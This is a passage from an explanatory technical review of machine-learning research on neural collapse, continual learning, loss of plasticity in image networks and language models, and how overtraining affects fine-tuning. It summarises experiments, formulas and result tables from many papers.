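Tight clusters leave empty space between the known classes. Suppose again that two classes have averages of 1 and −1, and a detector accepts anything within 1.96 standard deviations of either average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it accepts an unknown image at 0.2, which is 0.8 from the nearest average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it accepts only images within about 0.2 of an average, so it rejects this one.

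The compression that empties this space also removes differences within each class. If a network learns only to separate cats from dogs, collapse removes the difference between its representations of a black dog and a white one, so a probe can't use them to sort the animals by color.

Neither effect is inevitable. The argument about detection assumes that unknown images stay in the gaps between clusters, but a network that compresses its inputs strongly may also push unknown images onto a known cluster. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a loss term to tighten the clusters made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression makes models miss some unknown images with a simple structure. Researchers also disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues shows. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse helps detection,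 whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that nearly collapsed features hurt detection. Both agree that rescaling every feature vector to the same length helped.

Representations may transfer well even when their clusters are tight in some directions. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links successful transfer from a few examples to low variation along the directions that separate the classes. Image representations can still vary in other directions, which leaves information for other tasks.

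### Giving the two jobs to different layers

Harun and colleagues concluded that no single layer can do both jobs well, so they trained the encoder to stay spread out and built the projector to collapse. For the encoder, they added an entropy term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average over images of log(distance to the nearest other image)

The distance is measured between an image's feature vector and the nearest one in the same training batch, after both are rescaled to length 1. With α at 0.05, as in the main experiments, moving an image's nearest neighbor from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 adds about 0.12 to that image's loss. The penalty grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so the features cannot collapse completely. The researchers also replaced batch normalization, which rescales activity using averages over many images, with a method that treats each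 image separately.

The researchers set the weights of the projector's two layers to a simplex arrangement and never trained them. They rescaled the projector's output to length 1, which encourages collapse. The projector is rigid in both senses because its weights are frozen and its activity forms tight clusters.

For VGG17, the full method reduced detection error from 94.9% in an ordinary network to 65.1%, and transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9%. In all three networks, error on the known classes rose by less than one percentage point. For ViT-Tiny, however, transfer error hardly changed, falling from 52.7% to 52.6%.

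### Whether collapse is the cause

The correlations across layers cannot show that collapse causes either effect. A later layer is more collapsed than an earlier one, but it is also closer to the readout and comes after more processing. Harun and colleagues ran a better test with several versions of VGG17, changing the training and comparing the same part of the network each time.

| Version | Projector: collapse score | Projector: detection error | Encoder: collapse score | Encoder: transfer error |
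|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.39 | 65.1% | 2.18 | 41.9% |
| No entropy term | 0.26 | 67.5% | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| Batch normalization | 0.37 | 69.5% | 1.40 | 52.0% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% | 13.95 | 39.4% |
| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4% | 1.67 | 45.4% |
| Readout frozen as a simplex | 0.09 | 69.5% | 3.79 | 57.4% |

Some of these results support a causal link between collapse and transfer. Adding the entropy term loosened the encoder's clusters and reduced transfer error by 2.7 points. The version with a trainable projector had by far the loosest encoder clusters and the lowest transfer error.

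But replacing batch normalization reduced transfer error by 10.1 points, almost four times as much as adding the entropy term did, and differences in collapse explain little of that reduction. The version without the entropy term and the version with batch normalization had almost equally collapsed encoders, yet their transfer errors differed by more than seven points. Freezing the readout as a simplex left the encoder less collapsed than in the full method but raised transfer error by more than 15 points.

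The evidence that collapse improves detection is weaker. Projectors with one and two layers were almost equally collapsed, but the one-layer version let through 87.4% of unknown images, compared with 65.1% for the two-layer version. The one-layer projector also did slightly worse than its own encoder, which was much less collapsed. The version with a frozen readout had the tightest projector but not the best detection. The entropy term made the projector less collapsed but improved detection. In ViT-Tiny, the last layer of the ordinary network was slightly more collapsed than the new projector (2.47 compared with 2.75), but it let through 90.2% of unknown images, compared with 83.2% for the projector.

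These experiments make a good case for giving the two jobs to different layers. But how a layer becomes compressed, and what it receives from earlier layers, seem to matter at least as much as its collapse score, so the experiments do not show that a designer should simply make one layer as collapsed as possible and the other as loose as possible.

### Reserving a place for every future class

The evenly spaced geometry could also reduce forgetting, much of which occurs because the features change and no longer match the old readout. If every class has a permanent position, training can keep pulling the features back to positions that match the readout.

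Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, reserved a position for every class the network would ever see, including those still to come. The positions formed one simplex and served as a readout that never changed. The researchers trained the network on a large first set of classes and then froze most of it. In each of eight later sessions, it received a few images of some new classes. Only a small projection layer kept learning, from the new images and one stored average for each old class. The loss for each image was

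loss = ½ × (cosine between the image's features and its class's position − 1)²

To test the fixed readout separately from this loss, they also trained two versions with a standard loss, one with a trainable readout and one with a fixed readout. On miniImageNet, both began with an accuracy of about 85%. By the last session, accuracy had fallen to 50.0% with the trainable readout and 56.7% with the fixed one. Their own loss raised the latter to 58.3%. The method keeps the targets fixed but lets the projection layer change to meet them.

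Reserving positions requires knowing in advance how many classes will arrive. In *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also object that a frame with room for many classes packs the early ones too closely, so they expand the frame as classes arrive. After the first task, they find the simplex closest to the class averages the network has learned. Before each later task, they add new directions at right angles to those already in use and recompute every class's position.

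In a test on CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes split into ten tasks and 500 stored images, final accuracy was 48.9% with the expanding frame and 33.5% with a fixed one. Ten classes are 96.4 degrees apart in their own frame and 90.1 degrees apart in a frame built for 1,000 classes, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap in accuracy. Starting from an arbitrary frame and expanding it gave 45.0%, so part of the benefit came from fitting the first frame to features the network had already learned.

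### Why the old positions have to move

Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, proved that at most one old position in a simplex frame can stay put when a class is added. The cosine between any two positions is −1/(K − 1) with K classes and −1/K after one more is added, so no two positions can both stay fixed. For example, two classes point in opposite directions but three are 120 degrees apart, so at least one of the first two has to move when the third is added.

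The movement can be small, though. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the cosine between a class's old and new positions, as the number of classes grows from K to L, works out as

cosine = √((K − 1)/K) × √(L/(L − 1))

Going from 10 to 20 classes moves each old position by about 13 degrees, but going from 90 to 100 moves it by only about 2. Shifts of a few degrees can hardly explain why accuracy fell to 20.0% when Wang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that held the features close to those of the previous network. The features probably needed protection mainly because training on new classes disrupts old features regardless of where their targets are. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 23.2%, when they removed the pull toward the simplex, so the method needed both a target for the features and a limit on how far they moved. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning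 through Neural Collapse* (2025) also updates its frame as classes arrive, but trains a new layer for each task to align the features.

### Even spacing with frozen features

If the features cannot move at all, a simplex target makes no difference. Sezer considered linear readouts fitted to frozen features by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights. The usual target for an image is 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Replacing these targets with simplex positions changes each class's score to

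new score = (K × old score − sum of all the old scores) ÷ (K − 1)

With three classes, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.55, −0.2 and −0.35. The order stays the same because the sum of the scores is the same for every class, so the readout always picks the same class as the original scores. Yang and colleagues' network could benefit from a simplex because its projection layer was still learning.

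Sezer then changed the fitted weights directly, which can change the classifier's predictions. With features from a pretrained vision transformer, making every class's weight vector the same length raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 37.5% to 53.5% when the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. When all classes were equally common, it reduced accuracy from 68.6% to 63.1%.

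Making the angles equal while keeping the fitted lengths reduced accuracy by 7 to 11 points in all 40 runs with those features. The original cosines between classes ranged from −0.91 to 0.95, and Sezer argues that they reflected real similarities that equal angles erase. However, equal angles did not reduce accuracy when the lengths were also made equal. Replacing the weights with the nearest full simplex, which does both, gave the best results of all with the same features, including 56.4% on the very uneven data. Sezer attributes this to making the class directions nearly independent of each other.

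### Separable classes in the wrong task

A well-spaced readout also does not guarantee that the features are equally reliable for every class. In *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, Larue (2026) examined networks trained with Wang and colleagues' method on the same ten CIFAR-100 tasks, but with 200 stored images. The networks were right 85.5% of the time when they only had to choose among the ten classes of the correct task, but only 41.7% of the time when they had to choose among all 100.

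Larue split the second figure into two factors:

accuracy = share of images assigned to the right task × accuracy among those images

The networks chose a class from the right task for only 42.8% of the test images and the correct class for 41.7%, so once they had the right task, they chose the right class 97% of the time. Almost all the errors therefore came from comparing classes across tasks. The simplex favors no task, so the problem must lie in how the features fit it. The networks train on many images of the newest classes but only a few stored images of the old ones.

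The problem did not show up on the stored images, because the networks assigned almost all of them to the right task. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that long training squeezes stored examples together while other images stay spread out, which would explain this. When Larue used the stored images to correct the balance between tasks, accuracy on test images fell to 29.9%.

A different correction worked without retraining the features. Larue estimated how the feature space had changed during the latest task and moved the old class averages accordingly. The new score combined an image's match to the simplex with its distance from the moved class average, relative to that class's spread. This raised accuracy to 49.7%, but there was no gain without moving the averages. The improvement came from accounting for the clusters' deviations from the simplex and their unequal spreads, since the correction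 would change nothing if the features matched the simplex perfectly and every class had the same spread.

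## Networks that lose the ability to learn

A classifier whose clusters no longer separate black dogs from white ones might still learn to tell them apart if all its layers could keep training. That depends on its plasticity, which tends to decline over long training. Psychologists saw this decline in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that modern networks have the same problem across a wide range of designs and training methods.

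### Thousands of small tasks

Their main test, Continual ImageNet, draws pairs from 1,000 classes of photographs, which gives about half a million possible tasks. One task might be telling cats from houses, and the next telling stop signs from school buses. For each task, a small image network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and then classified 200 new ones. Before each task, the researchers set the readout's weights to zero, so the network had to learn a new readout on top of the hidden layers left by earlier tasks. The pairs were random, so the tasks did not get harder, and a new network would do as well on the 2,000th task as on the first.

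The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly in the early tasks, where guessing would get 50%. By the 2,000th task, they had lost much of this ability at every learning rate, and their accuracy was near or below that of a linear network. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

In another test, an 18-layer network started with five CIFAR-100 classes and received five more at a time until it had all 100. It kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting could not explain a loss of accuracy. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and its accuracy was 5% lower with all 100.

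A network can lose the ability to learn even when its task does not change. A simulated ant learned to walk on a floor with constant friction, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent's behavior determines what data it collects, so the ant's data changed even though the floor did not.

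### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent plus a slow turnover of hidden units. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit, called its utility:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of the unit's activity × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

Suppose a unit has an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. Its contribution at this step is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so a utility of 0.1 would rise to 0.102. After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

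1. Update the utility and age of every unit.
2. Count the units above a minimum age, multiply by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, find the unit above the minimum age with the lowest utility.
4. Give that unit new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, reset its utility and age, and subtract 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the output at first. Its utility is also zero, which would make it the next candidate for replacement. The minimum age gives it time to become useful.

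Units are replaced slowly. In the CIFAR-100 network, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so about one unit in that layer was replaced every 200 steps. But the network trained for about a million steps, enough for more than 5,000 replacements in the layer.

Continual backpropagation performed best on Continual ImageNet and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Simpler methods also helped. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which combines this penalty with small random changes to the weights, also worked well on Continual ImageNet but was only partly effective on CIFAR-100.

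### Dead units, large weights and repeated features

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in networks that learned up to 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Three internal changes accompanied the decline.

Some hidden units died, meaning they output zero for every image in a large sample. An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so a dead unit gets no gradient and its incoming weights stop changing. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units were dead by the end.

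The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes training diverge in the steep direction. At a safe rate of 0.01, the error in the shallow direction shrinks by 1% per step, so it takes 69 steps to halve.

The last change was a fall in effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns make up a layer's activity. If p is each pattern's share of the total strength, then

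effective rank = exp(−sum over patterns of p × ln p)

Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the strength, the effective rank is 1.38, because the second pattern adds little. A low effective rank can work well for the current task but leaves the network fewer distinct features to use in learning the next one.

These measures look less convincing as causes when set beside the effects of different training methods on the same shuffled digits.

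| Method | Weights | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Grow | Increase | Falls | Clear |
| L2 regularization | Stop growing | Still increase | Still falls | Reduced |
| Shrink and Perturb | Stop growing | Fewer | Lower than with plain gradient descent | Almost none |
| Dropout, which randomly silences units during training | As with plain gradient descent | As with plain gradient descent | As with plain gradient descent | Worse |
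| Adam, a widely used optimizer | As with plain gradient descent | About 60% | Large early drop | Catastrophic |

Shrink and Perturb kept the network plastic even though its rank was lower than under plain gradient descent. Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity without worsening any of the three measures. Dohare and colleagues accept that the loss must have other causes.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically, in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, how a high rank can mislead. They measure a network's ability to learn a task by the share of its loss that a given number of gradient steps removes, then construct high-rank networks that cannot learn at all. In one construction, 98 of 100 inputs produce well-separated hidden activity, giving an effective rank of 98, and the other two produce none. The new task asks for outputs of 1 and −1 for the two silent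 inputs and 0 for the rest. The readout starts at zero, so the outputs for the 98 inputs are already right. The other two inputs activate no units, so every gradient is zero and the network never improves. A sufficiently wide random network would remove nearly all the loss in one step.

The example is artificial, as Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues say. But the problem it shows applies to any measure that ignores the correct answers, because the same representation can be fine for one new task and useless for another. Their own measure uses the strength and consistency of the gradients on the new task, and it was more reliable than rank for ordering networks by their ability to learn.

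Counting dead units also misses the units that are always active. A ReLU that is active for every input behaves like a linear unit, so it adds no nonlinearity to the network. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) therefore measures each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is active. Whether a unit is on or off conveys 1 bit of information at a firing rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%.

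When Robine and colleagues reran Continual ImageNet, most units in the network trained without a remedy became inactive as accuracy dropped. One remedy, which resets units whose activity is low compared with the rest of their layer, eliminated most of the inactive units, but many of the remaining units fired for 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. On CIFAR-100, the same remedy left most units inactive and performed worse than no remedy. Continual backpropagation also produced many units that were nearly always active at first. Its accuracy improved after about 500 tasks, when the firing rates became more varied.

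In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, the best existing method pulled every weight back toward its random starting value. Such weight anchoring made Si and Qin's image network poor at new tasks when the anchor was the solution to an old task, but anchoring to the random starting point keeps the network able to learn. Robine and colleagues' own method leaves the learned weights in place and shifts each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate within a target range. In both tests, it matched or beat the methods that reset units.

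Gradient descent has trouble undoing some of this damage. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same activity for every input and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical whatever the new task requires. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes this as a general trap, in which "cloned neurons stay cloned, dead neurons stay dead". A ReLU that is inactive on one task can become active again if later inputs are different enough, but the gradient does not push it to do so. Random changes can make cloned units differ and reactivate dead ones, which would explain why Shrink and Perturb and continual backpropagation both work.

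In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. They found that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss for that task becomes nearly flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. This flatness may summarize the damage better than any single symptom, since dead units and duplicate units both remove directions in which the network could change its output.

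### Two opposite failures

A network can also become worse at new tasks because its representation separates inputs too much. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, distinguished two types of plasticity loss by measuring how a network stretches or shrinks small differences between inputs. Their measure, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, comes from the study of chaos. In its simplest form, for two very similar inputs, it is

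exponent = ln(distance between the representations ÷ distance between the inputs)

If the network shrinks the distance a hundredfold, the exponent is −4.6. If it stretches the distance a hundredfold, the exponent is +4.6.

The collapsed type results from the compression seen in neural collapse. Learning a task squeezes together the inputs within each class, and the squeezed regions accumulate from task to task. When images from a new task land in such a region, their representations are nearly identical, so the network can't distinguish them. The chaotic type results from stretching at the borders between classes. Learning stretches the space there to push the classes apart, and these stretched regions also accumulate. When new images land in one, the stretching greatly amplifies tiny differences between them, so the network can memorize every training image but classifies other images unreliably.

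Wang, Dai and colleagues tell the two types apart by comparing accuracy on training images with accuracy on new ones.

| Type | Exponents | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Very negative | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |
| Chaotic | Very positive | Stays high | Falls |

Wang, Dai and colleagues' theory predicts that collapse is more likely when the representation has few dimensions, and chaos is more likely when it has many. Small networks built to test this behaved as predicted. On real image collections, the researchers found collapse, chaos and mixtures of the two. The main results on Continual ImageNet cover only performance on new images, which gets worse in both cases, so they do not show whether a network has collapse or chaos.

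The two types also call for different remedies. A standard technique called Mixup smooths the overstretched borders by training a network on blends of images from different classes, with labels blended to match. An image that is half cat and half truck, for example, is labeled as half of each. To counter collapse, the researchers blended images within a class and gave the blends different labels, to train the network to keep those images apart. Combining the two methods worked better than the alternatives over long sequences of tasks. Reviving dead units alone seems unlikely to help a chaotic network, which can already fit its training data.

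### Eight languages in rotation

Larger networks lose plasticity more slowly. With the shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues found the most loss in the smallest networks, but some even in networks with layers of 10,000 units. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports the same pattern on other image tasks. Its largest networks were too big for a single graphics processor and still lost some plasticity. However, these were simple problems, and few people had tested language models on long series of natural-language tasks.

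J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, one of Dohare's coauthors, trained eight GPT-style models for *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* together with Tomas Figliolia and Beren Millidge at the AI company Zyphra. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, or weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

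Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with English. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles. The researchers reset the optimizer at every change of language, so leftover momentum from the previous language could not explain the results.

After each cycle, they made a copy of the model, trained it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and threw the copy away. Vietnamese was therefore new to the model every time. It is also unrelated to the other eight languages, which limits how much they could help. The researchers summarized each test by the area under the curve of error against training steps, which is smaller when the error falls sooner. They then compared it with the first test:

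change = 100 × (area after this cycle ÷ area after the first cycle − 1)

A negative change means that the model now learns Vietnamese more efficiently than it did after one cycle.

Practice on eight languages at first helped most of the models learn a ninth, Vietnamese, and it helped larger models more. The area fell by as much as 0.5% for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% for the one with 314 million. Eventually, every model started to get worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh.

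These effects are small. Changing the language that came just before the test alone altered the smallest model's result by 1.7%, with English helping most and Russian least. All the models could still learn Vietnamese, unlike the ant that could no longer walk. The evidence for plasticity loss is that results improved and then declined at every model size, with the decline generally starting later in larger models.

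### How much extra size delays the loss

To find the turning points more precisely, the researchers also tested the models after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They smoothed the results over three tests at a time and took the lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss. They then fitted a power law:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, again without the token table, and T is the onset, counted in tasks of 5 billion tokens.

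| Parameters | Observed onset, in tasks | Onset according to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 28 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 54 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 315 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 0.000013 gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to the point where other researchers saw longer pretraining start to harm the fine-tuning of models that size.

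Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time to onset by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. Doubling that time therefore takes 2.3 times as many parameters, and the researchers conclude that increasing a model's size is an inefficient way to protect its ability to learn. A model of any finite size would eventually lose that ability if it had to keep learning.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so with only eight models the data are also compatible with an exponent of 1, in which case doubling the size would double the onset. Of the curves the researchers fitted, the power law best predicted the onset of a model left out of the fit, but the curves diverge greatly at larger sizes.

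| Curve | Typical error for a left-out model | Predicted onset, 1 billion parameters | Predicted onset, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 60 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion tokens | 126 trillion tokens |
| Straight line in the logarithm of size | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion tokens |

One billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest model tested, and the power law and the straight line give nearly the same forecast at that size. At 70 billion parameters, the forecasts range from 1.2 to 126 trillion tokens, so the experiments give little indication of when a model of that size would begin to lose plasticity.

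The learning rate may also account for some of the apparent effect of size. The researchers tuned the rate for each model size using 5 billion tokens of English, and trained the smallest model at 0.003 and the largest at 0.001. Dohare and colleagues had found that such settings affect when the decline begins. All the models used the same schedule, in which the rate rose at the start of each task and then stayed constant. The decline might begin at a different time if the schedule lowered the rate over time.

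According to Zyphra's *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, models generally begin to lose plasticity only after training beyond the compute-optimal point, which is the amount of training that gives the best model for a given amount of computing. The largest model had been trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter by the time it lost plasticity. However, many developers do train small models beyond the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run.

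### An unchanging mixture

Developers normally mix a language model's training data instead of rotating through languages. Hernandez-Garcia and his colleagues therefore trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and tested them on Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. These models also improved at first and then declined, and the decline again began later in the larger models.

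Mixing languages in the training data may slow the loss of the ability to learn. The model with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens of mixed data to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been in its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time. But the mixed-data model was first tested after 5 billion tokens, while the other was first tested after 40 billion, when it had already benefited from a full cycle of languages. The mixed-data model therefore probably had an easier starting score to beat, which would account for some of the difference.

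Abrupt changes can do far more damage than this. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave the MNIST digits random labels and replaced all the labels at every new task. An unprotected network could learn the labels perfectly at first, but after 50 tasks it did no better than guessing, even on its training images. When they instead faded out the old labels in small steps before fading in the new ones, the network kept almost all of its ability to learn. Smaller steps worked better, and steps of 2% kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout.

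Liu and Mou propose that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. This helps explain why networks in laboratory tests fail so badly while ordinary language models seem to keep learning. It is also compatible with the decline on mixed data, which was much weaker and took hundreds of billions of tokens to appear. However, networks can get worse even when change is slow. In another of Dohare and colleagues' tests, this happened to networks with only five hidden units when the inputs changed one bit at a time.

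### No reliable warning sign

Hernandez-Garcia and his colleagues checked their language models for the symptoms others had found in image classifiers. They counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the model with 106 million, nearly 80% did. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, showed no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle, even though it kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese.

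Weight size was no better an indicator of whether a model was losing the ability to learn. The weights grew from the first cycle to the seventh in the 53-million model, while learning was still improving, and shrank for 12 cycles in the 106-million model after learning had begun to decline.

The attention heads, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token, also changed during training. A "collapsed" head concentrates on very few tokens, while a "lazy" one spreads its attention almost evenly over all of them, so it mostly averages them. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model but less common in the 106-million one. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million model and after it in the 12-million one.

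For now, the only dependable way to test whether a model can still learn is to train it on something new. This makes remedies harder to choose. Continual backpropagation resets units that contribute little, and stronger weight decay shrinks large weights, but neither symptom tracks the loss of learning ability closely enough to be identified as its cause.

### Rigid without remembering more

When Mermillod and colleagues' networks became entrenched, they learned late items poorly but forgot early ones less. If this trade-off always held, a network that had lost plasticity would at least retain early items well.

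The CIFAR-100 experiment is evidence against this, because the network became worse at learning without becoming any better at what it had learned early. After learning the classes in stages, it was less accurate over all 100 of them than a network trained from scratch. Dohare and colleagues also found no correlation between when a class was introduced and how well the network recognized it.

The language models trained on a constant mixture also lost some of their ability to learn, though they may well have continued to improve at the eight languages in the mixture. No language ever left their training data, so nothing in their training would have caused them to forget. Their loss of plasticity therefore cannot have been a side effect of preventing forgetting.

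Whether rigidity is useful depends on what has stopped changing. Frozen weights help preserve an old answer only if their unit is active for the old input and the readout uses it, so freezing a unit that is silent for every input protects nothing. An exact copy of another unit also stores nothing that the original does not. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) discusses lost plasticity as a long-term problem alongside the more immediate causes of forgetting. The link is plausible because a network with few working units left has to fit new material into the ones that old tasks still need.

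Restoring plasticity can still damage memory if the method doesn't distinguish useless units from temporarily unused ones. Continual backpropagation ranks units by their recent contributions, and a contribution made 500 steps ago counts for less than 1% as much as a new one. This did no harm in the CIFAR-100 experiment because the old classes kept appearing, so their units stayed in use. In a sequence of tasks without replay, a unit needed only for an old task would appear unused, and the algorithm could erase it. Resetting a unit therefore involves a stability-plasticity trade-off only if some task still needs that unit.

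## Fine-tuning language models: what can still change and what is kept

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pretrain it to predict text from a huge general collection, then fine-tune it on a narrower task, such as following instructions. The pretrained model has to be plastic enough to learn the new task and stable enough to keep its general abilities. Developers mostly choose pretraining settings by how well the model predicts text after pretraining, assuming that a better pretrained model will also be better after fine-tuning.

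### When longer pretraining makes a worse model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this assumption on OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model whose developers had published checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and chose the best learning rate for each.

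Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and by about 2% on science questions unrelated to the fine-tuning. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

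The term "catastrophic overtraining" overstates a loss of 2% or 3%, and the effect did not appear everywhere. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on the new task, though it lost more of some old abilities. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough for the effect to appear.

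The published checkpoints also differed in their learning rate, which fell as pretraining went on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, pretraining improved the models faster than it increased their sensitivity to noise, so the noisy models improved too. Later, the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy models got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

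Random noise gives a model nothing to learn, so the damage it does measures fragility rather than plasticity. After training on conversations, OLMo-1B showed both fragility and reduced plasticity, because it became worse at old tasks and at the new one. After training on images, it was only more fragile. The small models showed the same split when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each new task. Longer pretraining eventually worsened the prediction of web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, but worsened performance on the new task in only two. The scaling law for loss of plasticity, by contrast, concerns only the learning of new material.

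### Why more training makes old knowledge easier to damage

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Suppose it has d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, and each weight then receives random noise with a standard deviation of γ. Learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the expected error after the noise by about

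change in error = 2dγ²σ − σ²

The σ² term is the error that the new pattern removes. The other term is the extra error from noise, which grows because the network needs larger weights to represent the pattern. With d at 10 and γ at 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds only 0.2. A pattern of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 but adds 0.02, so the noisy network would do better without it.

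Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so the damage depends on how sharply the old error rises that way. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation for small changes:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

Moving the weights by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the error on the old task if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if the curvature is 1. Watts and colleagues found that the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rises as pretraining continues.

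In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the rise to the falling learning rate. Plain gradient descent diverges where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the curvature limit from 200 to 2,000. This rule is only a rough guide for language models, which use more complicated optimizers.

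Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because these models pick up new features and lose old ones more readily. This is consistent with the damage to old abilities, but it does not explain why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions.

The outcome of fine-tuning depends on the training method as well as the pretrained weights. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining did less harm to OLMo-1B checkpoints when fine-tuning switched gradually, rather than abruptly, from the pretraining loss to the new one. Replaying pretraining text also reduced the harm. Liu and Mou's image networks likewise kept more of their ability to learn when their labels changed gradually.

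### Stronger weight decay and better fine-tuning

One common pretraining setting can make a model easier to adapt. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step:

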